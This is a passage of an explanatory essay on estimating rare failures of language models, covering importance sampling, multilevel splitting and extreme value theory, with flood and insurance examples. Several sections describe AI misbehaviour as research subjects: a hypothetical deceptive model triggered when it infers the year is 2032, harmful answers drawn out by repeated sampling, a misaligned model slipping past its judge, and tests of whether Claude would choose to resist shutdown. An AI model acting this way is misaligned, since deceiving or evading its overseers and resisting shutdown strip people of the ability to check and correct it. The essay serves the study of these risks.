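The better form of extrapolation splits each activation vector into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The artificial samples are realistic only if the two parts are independent, but Wu and Hilton had ensured only that the parts were uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. When they gave the method many more samples, its performance improved and then levelled off, still worse than that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton concluded that the independence assumption was limiting the method.

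The benchmark also suited importance sampling. Every target had a probability of at least $10^{-9}$, so each had turned up among 4.3 billion random inputs, and the researchers could calculate which tokens made the model more likely to produce it. However, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the study, notes that more advanced sampling methods exist and might have done better still. It also describes single-token failures as unrealistic because a filter could easily block them.

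### Failures that no search can find

The Alignment Research Center nevertheless prefers methods that don't need a failing input, because some failing inputs may be impossible to find. Its clearest example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular 256-bit code is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate the code's probability as zero. But the probability is easy to estimate as $2^{-256}$, because hashes behave like random numbers.

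Hilton's (2025) talk *Low probability estimation* gives an example closer to AI safety. Suppose a model behaves well until it infers from the news articles in its input that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on old articles, but the model might detect other details that don't fit. They could instead randomise the details they can't predict, such as the president's name, so that some combination would be convincing. A method that examines the model's internals might then find three neurons that each respond to one detail and together trigger the bad behaviour. It could estimate how often all three would fire without anyone producing a convincing article.

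The Alignment Research Center illustrates the calculation with a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active on 1 input in 100, and they are independent, the probability is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which is too low for any sample to reveal the event. But if the features are not independent, the probability could be far higher, up to 1 in 100 if one cause activated all 20. The Center argues that even rough estimates could be enough to detect a deceptive model, because such a model would cause catastrophes far more often than a harmless model would by accident.

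The Center would also like to train models to have lower estimated failure probabilities. With importance sampling, that means finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, which is the adversarial training developers already do. Training against an estimate based on a model's internals could in principle reduce failures that nobody has found an example of.

So far this is more a research programme than a usable method. In October 2025, Hilton said that sampling was still ahead on language models and that his team had moved on to simpler networks with random weights. The approach has made progress on those networks, which are much more orderly than trained language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that a 2026 paper Hilton co-wrote introduces estimates for such networks that can be more accurate than sampling,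 even for rare events.

### The cost of an underestimate

Parulekar and Liu's own work begins with what happens when importance sampling finds no failing input. The estimate is then exactly zero, which they found was common for the rarest tokens in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. They therefore designed a loss function that remains finite at zero, so that researchers can compare methods without first adjusting the estimates:

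$$B(p, \hat p) = \int_{p}^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite, and $\alpha$ determines how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, once the loss is rescaled for the size of $p$, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3.0. At $\alpha = 2$, which is essentially Wu and Hilton's loss, a tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate gives only 1.4.

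They also built a new estimator, which applies multilevel splitting to a model's activations instead of its inputs. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it did better than all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the better form of extrapolation on the two-layer model. With $\alpha = 2$, the extrapolation method did better than the new estimator. The extrapolation method tends to overestimate, which this loss function penalizes only lightly.

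The choice of $\alpha$ is therefore partly a decision about which mistakes matter. If the payments company overestimates $p$ tenfold, it may pay for unnecessary checks or delay a useful product, whereas underestimating $p$ tenfold means it will misdirect ten times as many payments as it planned for. Most companies would rather overestimate. Multiplying the more accurate estimate by ten is a better way to do this than choosing a method that happens to overestimate, because the company then knows how large its safety margin is, and the other method might not overestimate on another model.

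Neither method is accurate enough to use without a margin for error. Errors varied across tokens with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or factors of about 4 to more than 1,000. The smallest "true" probabilities are also uncertain, because 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits at a probability of $10^{-9}$, which gives a standard error of 48%.

Splitting on activations may also reach points that don't correspond to any text a user could type, because it searches a fitted distribution of activations. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, to be combined with tests on actual inputs.

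### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, all the randomness comes from the input. Chatbots usually also sample their words at random, so the same query may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied this second kind of randomness, which determines a query's elicitation probability. They put 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test to five small open models, 10,000 times each, without jailbreaks. The table shows how many requests got at least one harmful answer.

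| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would rate Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe. With repeated sampling, Llama gave harmful answers to noticeably more of the requests than Qwen did. All five models tested are small, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's leading systems, but a one-answer test can miss harmful answers from any model that samples its answers.

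Sampling every request 10,000 times takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more readily. They weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The alteration has to be moderate, because a heavily altered model writes answers that the original would almost never give, which makes the weights erratic. This method let them estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

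The method is more efficient than ordinary sampling, but its accuracy has been tested only down to probabilities of around $10^{-4}$, because the researchers checked it against only 10,000 ordinary samples. Their comparison also leaves out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer, which are the requests where testers most need the method. Some of the reported estimates are far smaller, including one of $5\times10^{-12}$ for Phi-4. By the rule of three, 10,000 samples with no harmful answer can only show that the probability is below $3\times10^{-4}$, which is about 60 million times the Phi-4 estimate.

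A precise estimate for one query may also be a poor predictor of the risk from a similar one. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was just under one in a million, but for one of the rewordings it was 19%. For another request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability was exactly zero for the original wording and 14% for a rewording. Forecasting the risk from unseen queries therefore requires estimates for many queries.

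All these figures depend on the judge, here a small language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful answers. False alarms distort the estimates more as failures become rarer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a true failure probability of one in a million will look about 100 times higher. Importance sampling can't correct this, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, not how often those answers are harmful. The judge can also miss harmful answers, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that the judge doesn't notice.

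The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason before answering. In principle the method extends to conversations and agents by multiplying the weights for successive turns. But if each turn's weight can be anywhere between one half and two, the weights for 20-turn conversations can differ by a factor of a trillion, and a handful of conversations may determine the estimate. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't apply it to most commercial models.

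### When failures cluster

Importance sampling saves the most work when failures have something in common. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found examples of this in school mathematics. They varied the names and numbers in nine word problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In one of these, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

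The researchers used such patterns to improve their sampling. They began by choosing names and numbers uniformly at random, then increased the frequency of those that appeared in failures, and repeated this ten times. In the final estimate, they weighted each failure to correct for the changed frequencies. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. In many other cases it needed only two to five times fewer, and in a few it needed no fewer.

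The largest saving came with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a problem in which most failures contained the number 35. The saving was a factor of 156 when the researchers took the majority answer from 16 attempts, but only 1.06 with four attempts. Voting over more attempts removes random slips and leaves the errors that the model makes consistently. For the payments agent, importance sampling would therefore help greatly with an invoice layout that the agent always misreads, but hardly at all with slips that could happen on any invoice.

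"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Most of the failure rates Kim and colleagues measured were at least ten times higher. They excluded combinations of model and problem with too few failures for a reliable estimate. Where they found no failures in a million samples, they reported an ordinary binomial upper limit on the failure rate, about 5 in a million. The study shows how to measure moderately rare failures more efficiently, but for the most reliable combinations it still relies on a large test that finds no failures.

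### Failures that nobody suspected

Better sampling can weaken a probability bound. In the invoice test, the tester found 50 failures among the fraudulent invoices and none among the 50,000 ordinary ones. By the rule of three, the agent could still fail on up to 6 in 100,000 ordinary invoices, so the 95% upper bound on its overall failure probability is about $6\times10^{-5}$, or 600 misdirected payments a day. Concentrating on fraud cut the number of test invoices needed for the estimate by a factor of thousands, but a test of 100,000 typical invoices without a failure would have given a bound half as high.

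The bound is loose because it allows for failures that the tester had no reason to suspect, which the estimate omits unless one turns up. Kim and colleagues partly protect against such omissions by drawing between 10% and 50% of their samples from the original distribution. This keeps every part of the input space in the test and, with a 10% share, limits each sample's weight to ten. But if there are no failures in a test with a 10% share, the guaranteed bound is $30/n$ instead of the $3/n$ from ordinary sampling.

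Multilevel splitting can also miss failures. Suppose one kind of prompt causes runaway answers, while similar prompts get short answers. If one in 10,000 prompts is of this kind, the first 1,000 samples have about a 10% chance of including any. When they include none, the search will concentrate on other prompts that produce long answers. The final estimate may then look precise while leaving out this cause of failure.

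This is a reason to search from several starting points, such as fraud, unusual currencies and very long invoices, and to keep part of the budget for ordinary sampling. Even then, the searches can only raise the estimate by finding new failures, and they can't show that no others remain.

### Real requests and artificial ones

Importance sampling requires the tester to know how likely each request is under the reference distribution. Nobody can write down the probability of a particular conversation with a chatbot, so researchers have used artificial distributions. Wu and Hilton's inputs were mostly strings of unrelated tokens. RARETRAP uses a small language model to turn random numbers into 40 tokens, and the resulting prompts are odd enough that the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

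The estimates depend heavily on the distribution of prompts. When Eshra and colleagues changed the small language model that generates the prompts, some estimates changed by a factor of up to about 100. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of a runaway answer was 55% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. The researchers say their figures are meant for comparing models on the same prompts, not for estimating how often these behaviours occur in deployment. On one shared set of prompts, the probability of a runaway answer ranged from 0.1% to 100% across ten open models.

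A developer with recorded conversations can avoid the problem. If it has a million of them, each has a probability of one in a million, so the developer can oversample the ones that look risky and calculate the weights exactly. A method like that of Angell and colleagues could then estimate the chance of a harmful answer in each sampled conversation. Together, these steps would account for randomness in both the requests and the model's answers.

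## What does extreme value theory allow one to extrapolate?

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting find rare failures by changing what the tester samples. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, extrapolates from an ordinary sample to values larger than any in it. It requires a quantity that varies in size, such as a water level, an insurance loss or, in the work of Jones and colleagues on language models, an elicitation probability, so it cannot be applied to a test that records only passes and failures.

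Extreme value theory appeals to people who have to plan for events too rare to be likely to appear in their records. According to *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022), nuclear regulators require an estimate of the sea level that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in a given year. The longest tide records cover a few centuries at most.

### Two theorems about large values

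By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent values is approximately normal, almost whatever distribution the values come from. The *Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem* is the counterpart for maxima. Let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ independent values from the same distribution. Suppose that, after subtracting some number $b_n$ and dividing by some positive number $a_n$, the distribution of $M_n$ settles down to a limit as $n$ grows, and that the limit isn't a single point. Then, apart from a change of location and scale, the limit must have the form

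$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}\left(\frac{M_n-b_n}{a_n}\le x\right)=\exp\left\{-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right\}, \qquad 1+\xi x>0$$

When $\xi = 0$, the formula becomes $\exp(-e^{-x})$. So one number, the *shape parameter* $\xi$, determines the kind of limit.

*Extreme Value Theory as a Risk Management Tool* (Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky, 1999) gives the example of insurance claims that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10,000. The largest of 100 such claims has a 49% chance of reaching $50,000 but only a 0.45% chance of reaching $100,000. Extreme value theory's limiting formula gives almost exactly the same probabilities. An insurer who saw a claim of $100,000 would have good reason to doubt the exponential model.

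A maximum uses only one value from each sample. The *Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem* makes use of every value above a high threshold $u$. For the same distributions as in the first theorem, and with the same $\xi$, the amount by which a value exceeds the threshold approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

$$\mathbb{P}(X-u\le x\mid X>u)\approx 1-\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

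The scale $\beta$ depends on the threshold and sets the typical size of the excesses. When $\xi=0$, the right-hand side is the exponential distribution $1-e^{-x/\beta}$. As $u$ rises towards the largest possible value, or towards infinity if there is none, the biggest gap between the two sides over all $x$ shrinks to zero.

To extrapolate, an analyst fits $\xi$ and $\beta$ to the excesses and estimates the probability $\zeta$ of exceeding the threshold from how often it happens in the data. The excess that a new value has probability $p$ of surpassing is then

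$$x_p=\frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{p}\right)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

or $\beta\ln(\zeta/p)$ when $\xi = 0$.

### What the shape parameter does

A negative shape means the distribution has an upper limit, at an excess of $\beta/|\xi|$. If the shape is zero, as it is for the normal distribution, the tail eventually falls off roughly exponentially, so each tenfold drop in probability adds about the same amount to the excess. If the shape is positive, the tail follows a power law, and each tenfold drop in probability eventually multiplies the value by $10^{\xi}$.

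Suppose values exceed the threshold 1% of the time and the scale is 1. The table shows the excess that corresponds to each of three smaller probabilities.

| Shape $\xi$ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.75 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 2.30 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.25 | 3.11 | 8.6 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 4.32 | 18 | 198 |

The largest answer is about two and a half times the smallest at 1 in 1,000, and 55 times at 1 in a million.

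The estimates differ even more for the probability of a given outcome. Suppose an excess of 10 would be a catastrophe. With a shape parameter of −0.25, it is impossible, because no excess can be larger than 4. With a shape parameter of 0, it happens in about one in 2.2 million cases, compared with about one in 15,000 at 0.25 and one in 3,600 at 0.5.

Choosing between these shapes takes a lot of data. With $k$ values above the threshold, the standard error of the estimated shape is roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$. A test of 10,000 requests leaves about 100 such values, so if the true shape is 0.25, the standard error is 0.125 and a typical 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.5. With the scale held at 1, the excess at 1 in a million could then be between 9 and 198. A million requests would narrow this range to between 31 and 42, but a sample of that size would already contain, on average, one value that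 extreme.

### Thresholds, intervals and infinite means

The theorem holds in the limit of a very high threshold, but such a threshold leaves few values to fit. A low threshold leaves plenty, but many come from the ordinary part of the distribution, where the formula may not apply. Embrechts and colleagues call the best threshold "difficult (if not impossible)" to find. Analysts therefore fit the model at many thresholds and look for a range over which the estimated shape parameter barely changes. They also plot the average excess against the threshold. Where the generalized Pareto distribution fits, the plot is a straight line, which slopes upward if the shape parameter is positive.

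Embrechts and colleagues estimated the tail of 8,043 industrial fire insurance claims. For thresholds below 300, in the units of their data, the estimated shape parameter stayed between 0.7 and 0.9. Their estimates of the size exceeded by one claim in a thousand were between 1,400 and 1,500, but the 95% intervals ran from 500 to about 2,200. About eight of the 8,043 claims should be larger than that size, so estimating it doesn't require extrapolating beyond the data. The intervals would be wider for rarer, larger claims.

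A confidence interval for a distant quantile should extend further above the estimate than below it, because an error in the shape parameter can raise the estimate much more than it can lower it. The simplest method adds and subtracts the same amount from the estimate. *Profile likelihood* includes every value of the quantile that the data don't make too implausible, so the upper side can be longer.

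With a shape between 0.7 and 0.9, even the average claim is hard to estimate. The mean excess over the threshold is

$$\mathbb{E}[X-u\mid X>u]=\frac{\beta}{1-\xi}, \qquad \xi<1$$

which is 3.3 times the scale at a shape of 0.7 and 10 times at 0.9. When the shape reaches 1, the mean is infinite. Any real set of claims still has a finite average, but the average doesn't settle down as claims accumulate, because every so often a new claim is large enough to drag it upwards. The variance is infinite from a shape of 0.5. According to Embrechts and colleagues, insurance losses often have shapes between 0.5 and 1, and daily stock returns between 0.2 and 0.5.

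The expected-loss calculation for the payments agent assumed an average loss of $500 per failure. If the losses had a shape parameter of 1 or more and no upper limit, the average would be infinite. The cap of $100,000 a day makes the average finite, but its value would then depend on where the company set the cap.

### What has to stay the same

In their basic form, the theorems of extreme value theory require independent values from one unchanging distribution. Extrapolation also requires the fitted curve to remain accurate beyond the data.

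Embrechts and colleagues tested the method under favourable conditions, on a simulated series in which large movements tend to cluster, as they do in financial markets. They fitted a power-law tail to the first 10,000 values and compared its forecasts with the other 89,000. It predicted 14 values above 10, and there were 16. It also predicted one value above 20, which was higher than any of the first 10,000, and there was one. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have predicted almost none above 10.

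The simulated series was not independent, but independence is the easiest assumption to relax. Analysts estimate an *extremal index*, which is roughly one divided by the average number of extreme values in a cluster, and reduce the effective sample size accordingly. The index was 0.835 in the simulation. For storm floods, analysts can more simply keep only the highest level from each storm. The correction works when clusters are short and the data contain many of them. It can't account for a common shock that has never occurred, such as the first faulty update to make an agent misdirect a thousand payments.

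The process also has to be stable, or to change in a way that analysts can correct for. Sea level, for example, rises slowly enough for them to subtract the trend. Correction is harder for an AI developer that replaces its model every few months, because each new model may have a different tail.

The last assumption, that the curve continues, is impossible to check with the data at hand. The theorem gives it only partial support, because it limits the absolute error in the fitted probabilities, whereas distant extrapolation needs a small relative error. In the example above, an outcome with a probability of 1 in a million makes up 1 in 10,000 of the values above the threshold. An error of 1 in 1,000 in the fitted probabilities would be undetectable in most data sets, yet it is ten times that share. In *Extreme value theory and high quantile convergence*, Makarov shows that for a wide class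 of distributions, the relative error in high quantiles does not shrink uniformly.

The curve may also change for a physical reason. David van Dantzig, the mathematician who analysed Dutch storm floods in the 1950s, noticed that the frequencies of the highest floods seemed to bend away from the trend. He suggested that a different type of storm might cause them. If so, a curve fitted to the more common floods would describe a different type of storm from the one that causes the highest floods.

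### Dutch dikes

Flood defence in the Netherlands is probably the best-known use of the theory. Until the mid-twentieth century, Dutch engineers set the height of a dike by adding about half a metre to the highest water level on record, according to Embrechts, Hofert and Chavez-Demoulin in *Risk Revealed*. At Hoek van Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, the record was 3.28 m above the national reference level, so the rule gives a height of about 3.78 m. On 1 February 1953, the water there reached 3.85 m. The flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands.

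*The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy* (Voorendt, 2015) describes how the engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder extrapolated flood levels beyond the historical record. He counted how often high tides between 1888 and 1937 had exceeded each level, found that the frequencies fell along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and extended the line. A government committee used his work to set a design level of 4.00 to 4.05 m, with a 1 in 300 chance of a higher flood each year. That level would have been high enough for the 1953 flood, but many existing dikes were still too low when it came. An earlier committee had instead assumed that the largest wind-driven rise in water level ever observed at Hoek van Holland, 2.80 m, was also the largest possible, but the 1953 storm raised the water by 3.04 m.

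After the 1953 flood, the government's Delta Committee chose a level of 5.00 m for Hoek van Holland, with an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of a higher flood each year. Van Dantzig's institute had extrapolated to 5.13 m for the same probability and eventually called 5.00 m "not entirely unacceptable", though on the low side. The committee also reached 5.00 m by a physical argument, that the water could have been 1.15 m higher if, among other things, the storm had taken the worst track and coincided with a higher tide. Even so, it advised using its extrapolated curve only with "great caution". According to *Extreme-value Statistics* (2024), the dikes, dams and floodgates that the Dutch built or reinforced after 1953 relied on such predictions.

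The estimate has held up fairly well. A 2014 analysis of 150 years of data put the 1 in 10,000 level at 4.84 m. *Update van de statistiek van extreme zeewaterstand en wind* (de Valk and van den Brink, 2023), a report for the Dutch meteorological institute, put it at 4.61 m. These figures are only roughly comparable because their adjustments for sea level rise differ.

The extrapolation works tolerably mainly because the tail is close to exponential, so a large error in the probability requires only a modest change in dike height. The Delta Committee treated the 1953 flood as roughly a 1 in 250 event, and its 1 in 10,000 level was 1.15 m higher. With an exponential tail, each tenfold drop in probability adds about 70 cm. If the committee's probability was too low by a factor of ten, raising the dikes by another 70 cm would correct the error.

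Even so, more than a century of measurements isn't enough on its own. De Valk and van den Brink found that with a generalized Pareto tail, the 95% interval is about 2 m wide for the 1 in 10,000 level and about 6 m wide for a flood expected once in ten million years, which the Dutch safety assessment now has to consider in some places. The measurements up to 1955 and those after give very different tails, although de Valk and van den Brink think chance can explain the difference.

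The comparison also exposes a flaw in the intervals. The years after 1955 had no flood like that of 1953, so they give a lower shape parameter, lower extreme levels and a narrower interval. The estimates from the full record lie well outside that interval. An analyst with a record without a disaster will therefore tend to underestimate both the danger and the uncertainty, while one who has seen a disaster will tend to overestimate both. A developer whose tests happened to miss a system's worst behaviour will likewise tend to underestimate both.

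De Valk and van den Brink dealt with the problem by finding more information about the tail's shape, which they identify as the main source of uncertainty. They used about 8,000 years of simulated weather and water levels, and corrected the simulation's errors with real measurements. This reduced the standard deviation of the estimate for Hoek van Holland from 26 cm in the previous assessment to 17 cm. They also replaced the generalized Pareto tail with another form that had given more reliable results. The approach assumes that the simulated storms have the right tail, and atmospheric physics provides some support for this assumption.

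### A Swedish storm

Insurers face heavier tails than dike builders do. *On predicting the next very severe wind storm loss* (Pramsten, 1997) reports a forecast based on the Swedish insurer Länsförsäkringar's 46 storm losses between 1982 and 1993. The estimated shape parameter was about 0.7. The table shows the amounts, in millions of Swedish kronor, that the company's loss from a single storm had a 10% and a 1% chance of exceeding.

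| Chance of a larger loss | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 215 | 473 |
| 1% | 366 | 1,149 | 2,497 |

In January 2005, the storm Gudrun cost the company 2,912 million kronor, according to *Multivariate GPD & mixtures* by Rootzén, one of the statisticians behind the forecast. The forecast had given a 1% chance that a loss would exceed a certain level within 15 years, and Gudrun exceeded that level after 12. Inflation since the forecast explains part of the excess.

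The 1% forecast seems to have been too low, although one surprise isn't enough to show this. Rootzén notes that storms in 1902 and 1969 were probably comparable to Gudrun. If they would have cost the company as much, two such storms in about a century would imply a chance of roughly one in four of a loss that large over 15 years. The forecast was based on only 12 years of losses, and checking older weather records might have improved it more than any refinement of the statistics.

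The forecast was more useful for judging how large an extreme loss could be. Pramsten assumed that the company's reinsurance, the cover it buys from other insurers, ended at 850 million kronor. The fitted model gives a chance of between 3% and 4% that a storm loss would exceed this limit within 12 years and, if one did, roughly a one in six chance that it would reach Gudrun's level. A company that took the one-in-six figure seriously would have planned for losses far above its reinsurance limit.

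Large jumps are normal with such heavy tails. Far out in a power-law tail, the chance that a new record is at least $r$ times the old one is $r^{-1/\xi}$. For a shape of 0.7, 37% of new records are at least double the previous one, and 21% are at least triple. Pramsten's examples include Hurricane Andrew in 1992, which cost three times as much as the previous American record. California's earthquake insurers saw an even larger jump. Their worst yearly loss ratio (claims relative to premiums) between 1971 and 1993 was 129.8. The Northridge earthquake pushed it to 2,272.7 in 1994, over 17 times the old record. Even with a shape of 1, only about one new record in 17 would be a jump that large.

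Pramsten separates uncertainty about next year's storms, which would remain even if the company knew the true model, from uncertainty about the model itself. There is supposed to be a 1% chance that the coming year's loss will exceed the table's figure of 366 million kronor. If the parameters are wrong, the chance might be 5%, and the company should expect a larger loss once every 20 years instead of once every 100. Rootzén recommends prediction intervals that allow for uncertainty in the parameters, and warns that simple ones are usually less reliable than stated.

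Two models can both fit the data well and still give different estimates of the risk. About 72% of the loss from the windstorm Gudrun came from damage to forests, so *Univariate and bivariate GPD methods for predicting extreme wind storm losses* (Brodin and Rootzén, 2009) compared a model of the total loss with one that treats buildings and forests separately. Both fitted the data well, but the model with separate losses gave lower estimates of the risk, except in extreme cases.

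### Compared with what?

Extreme value theory is appealing partly because the alternatives are poor. The old Dutch rule of adding half a metre was also an extrapolation, but it gave no probability or margin of error, and nobody could say why half a metre was better than one. Pramsten similarly objects to planning for a "worst case", because two experts may never agree on what it is and there is no way to measure how wrong they are.

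Pramsten also considers a cruder approach, an exposure bound, in which an insurer adds up everything it has insured against a single storm and stops selling policies once the total reaches a limit. He thinks this is far too conservative, since most buildings in a storm suffer only partial damage, and objects that it ignores all the evidence from past losses. That objection is fair for an insurer with decades of claims, but weaker for a company deploying a new AI agent, which may have few losses to learn from.

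Statisticians who work on finance have been cautious about the theory too. In *Pitfalls and Opportunities in the Use of Extreme Value Theory in Risk Management*, Diebold, Schuermann and Stroughair (1998) judged optimism about it "partly appropriate but also partly exaggerated". Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky were more enthusiastic, but warned that their graphical tools must be used carefully on financial data because of its complicated dependence.

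The Dutch and Swedish forecasts both extrapolated roughly a hundredfold beyond their data. The Dutch used about a century of tides to estimate a 1 in 10,000 year flood, and the Swedes used 12 years of storms to estimate a loss expected about once in 1,500 years. A hundredfold extrapolation added about 1.4 m of water with an exponential tail, but it multiplies the loss by about 25 with a shape of 0.7, or by about 63 with a shape of 0.9. How far one can safely extrapolate therefore depends less on the number of years or tests than on the shape and how precisely the analyst knows it.

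An analyst can at least show how the estimate changes with the threshold and the shape parameter, and look for evidence from outside the sample, as the Dutch did with simulated weather, so that the extrapolation is easy to challenge. Kinds of disaster that have never occurred are a separate problem, because the data may contain no sign of them. Rootzén recommends that organisations develop systematic ways of thinking about "not yet seen" disasters, and asks whether statisticians should be involved at all.

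## How accurate are extreme value forecasts of language model failures?

Jones and colleagues at Anthropic apply extreme value theory to elicitation probabilities, meaning the probability that a given query draws a harmful answer. A query that draws one once in 10,000 attempts is much riskier than one that does so once in a billion, although a single answer to either would almost certainly be harmless. Their method uses the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger deployment.

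### From ten scores to a forecast

The tester measures the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query and converts it to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Riskier queries get higher scores. Scores have no upper limit, but every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a tester can extend a line through them as far as necessary. Extending a line through the logarithms of the probabilities could give a probability above 1. For example, if the probability rose from 0.001 for the 1-in-100 query to 0.01 for the 1-in-1,000 query and kept rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in rarity, it would reach 10 for the 1-in-a-million query.

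The tester then takes the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the query with the highest score counts as the 1-in-1,000 query, and the one with the tenth highest counts as the 1-in-100 query. The tester plots the ten scores against the logarithm of how rare each query is, fits a straight line to the points, and extends it to rarer queries. Suppose the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.001, the 1-in-1,000 query has one of 0.01, and the line passes through both points.

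| Query | $-\ln p$ | Score $\psi$ | Elicitation probability $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 1.36 | −0.31 | 0.26 |

The score rises by about 0.41 at each step, which multiplies $-\ln p$ by two thirds. The riskiest query in the test produced the behaviour only once in a hundred attempts, but a service handling ten million such queries a day would receive about ten a day with an elicitation probability of at least 0.26.

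A straight line corresponds to a shape parameter of zero. Extreme value theory also allows other shapes, and Jones and colleagues justify their choice by analogy. When developers train language models with more computing power, the logarithm of the model's average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar line. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't prove that the line continues. A tail through the same two measured points would give 0.05 for the 1-in-a-million query with a shape parameter of −0.25, and 0.94 with a shape parameter of 0.25.

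### Anthropic's tests

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, Jones and colleagues drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They had also measured the probabilities for those other requests, so they could check every forecast. To save compute, they calculated the probability that a model would answer with one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model instead of thousands of sampled answers.

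For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries. They call this the log-normal method, and its forecasts of the worst queries depend mostly on ordinary ones. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal method |
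|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer can't tell in advance which group a forecast belongs to, because the method gives no margin of error. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

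The extreme value forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Its average error fell from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The log-normal method barely improved, because additional ordinary queries provide little information about the worst ones. Errors were largest in forecasts of the share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability, where a modest underestimate of how fast the scores rise can make a dangerous query seem thousands of times rarer than it is.

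Some of the large errors are in forecasts of tiny probabilities. In absolute terms, the average errors for the highest elicitation probability were below 0.02, because a model is unlikely to produce any one exact sentence. A model can phrase the same harmful information in many ways, so the probability of one sentence is a poor measure of the danger.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to what a developer wants to know, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information anywhere. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, the forecasts' average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. These forecasts were also easier to get right, because sampling a few hundred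 answers can detect only fairly common failures, which leave less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

They also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose options such as resisting a shutdown. Extreme value forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When they combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model that picks a bad option may behave differently when it can act.

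### How far the results carry over

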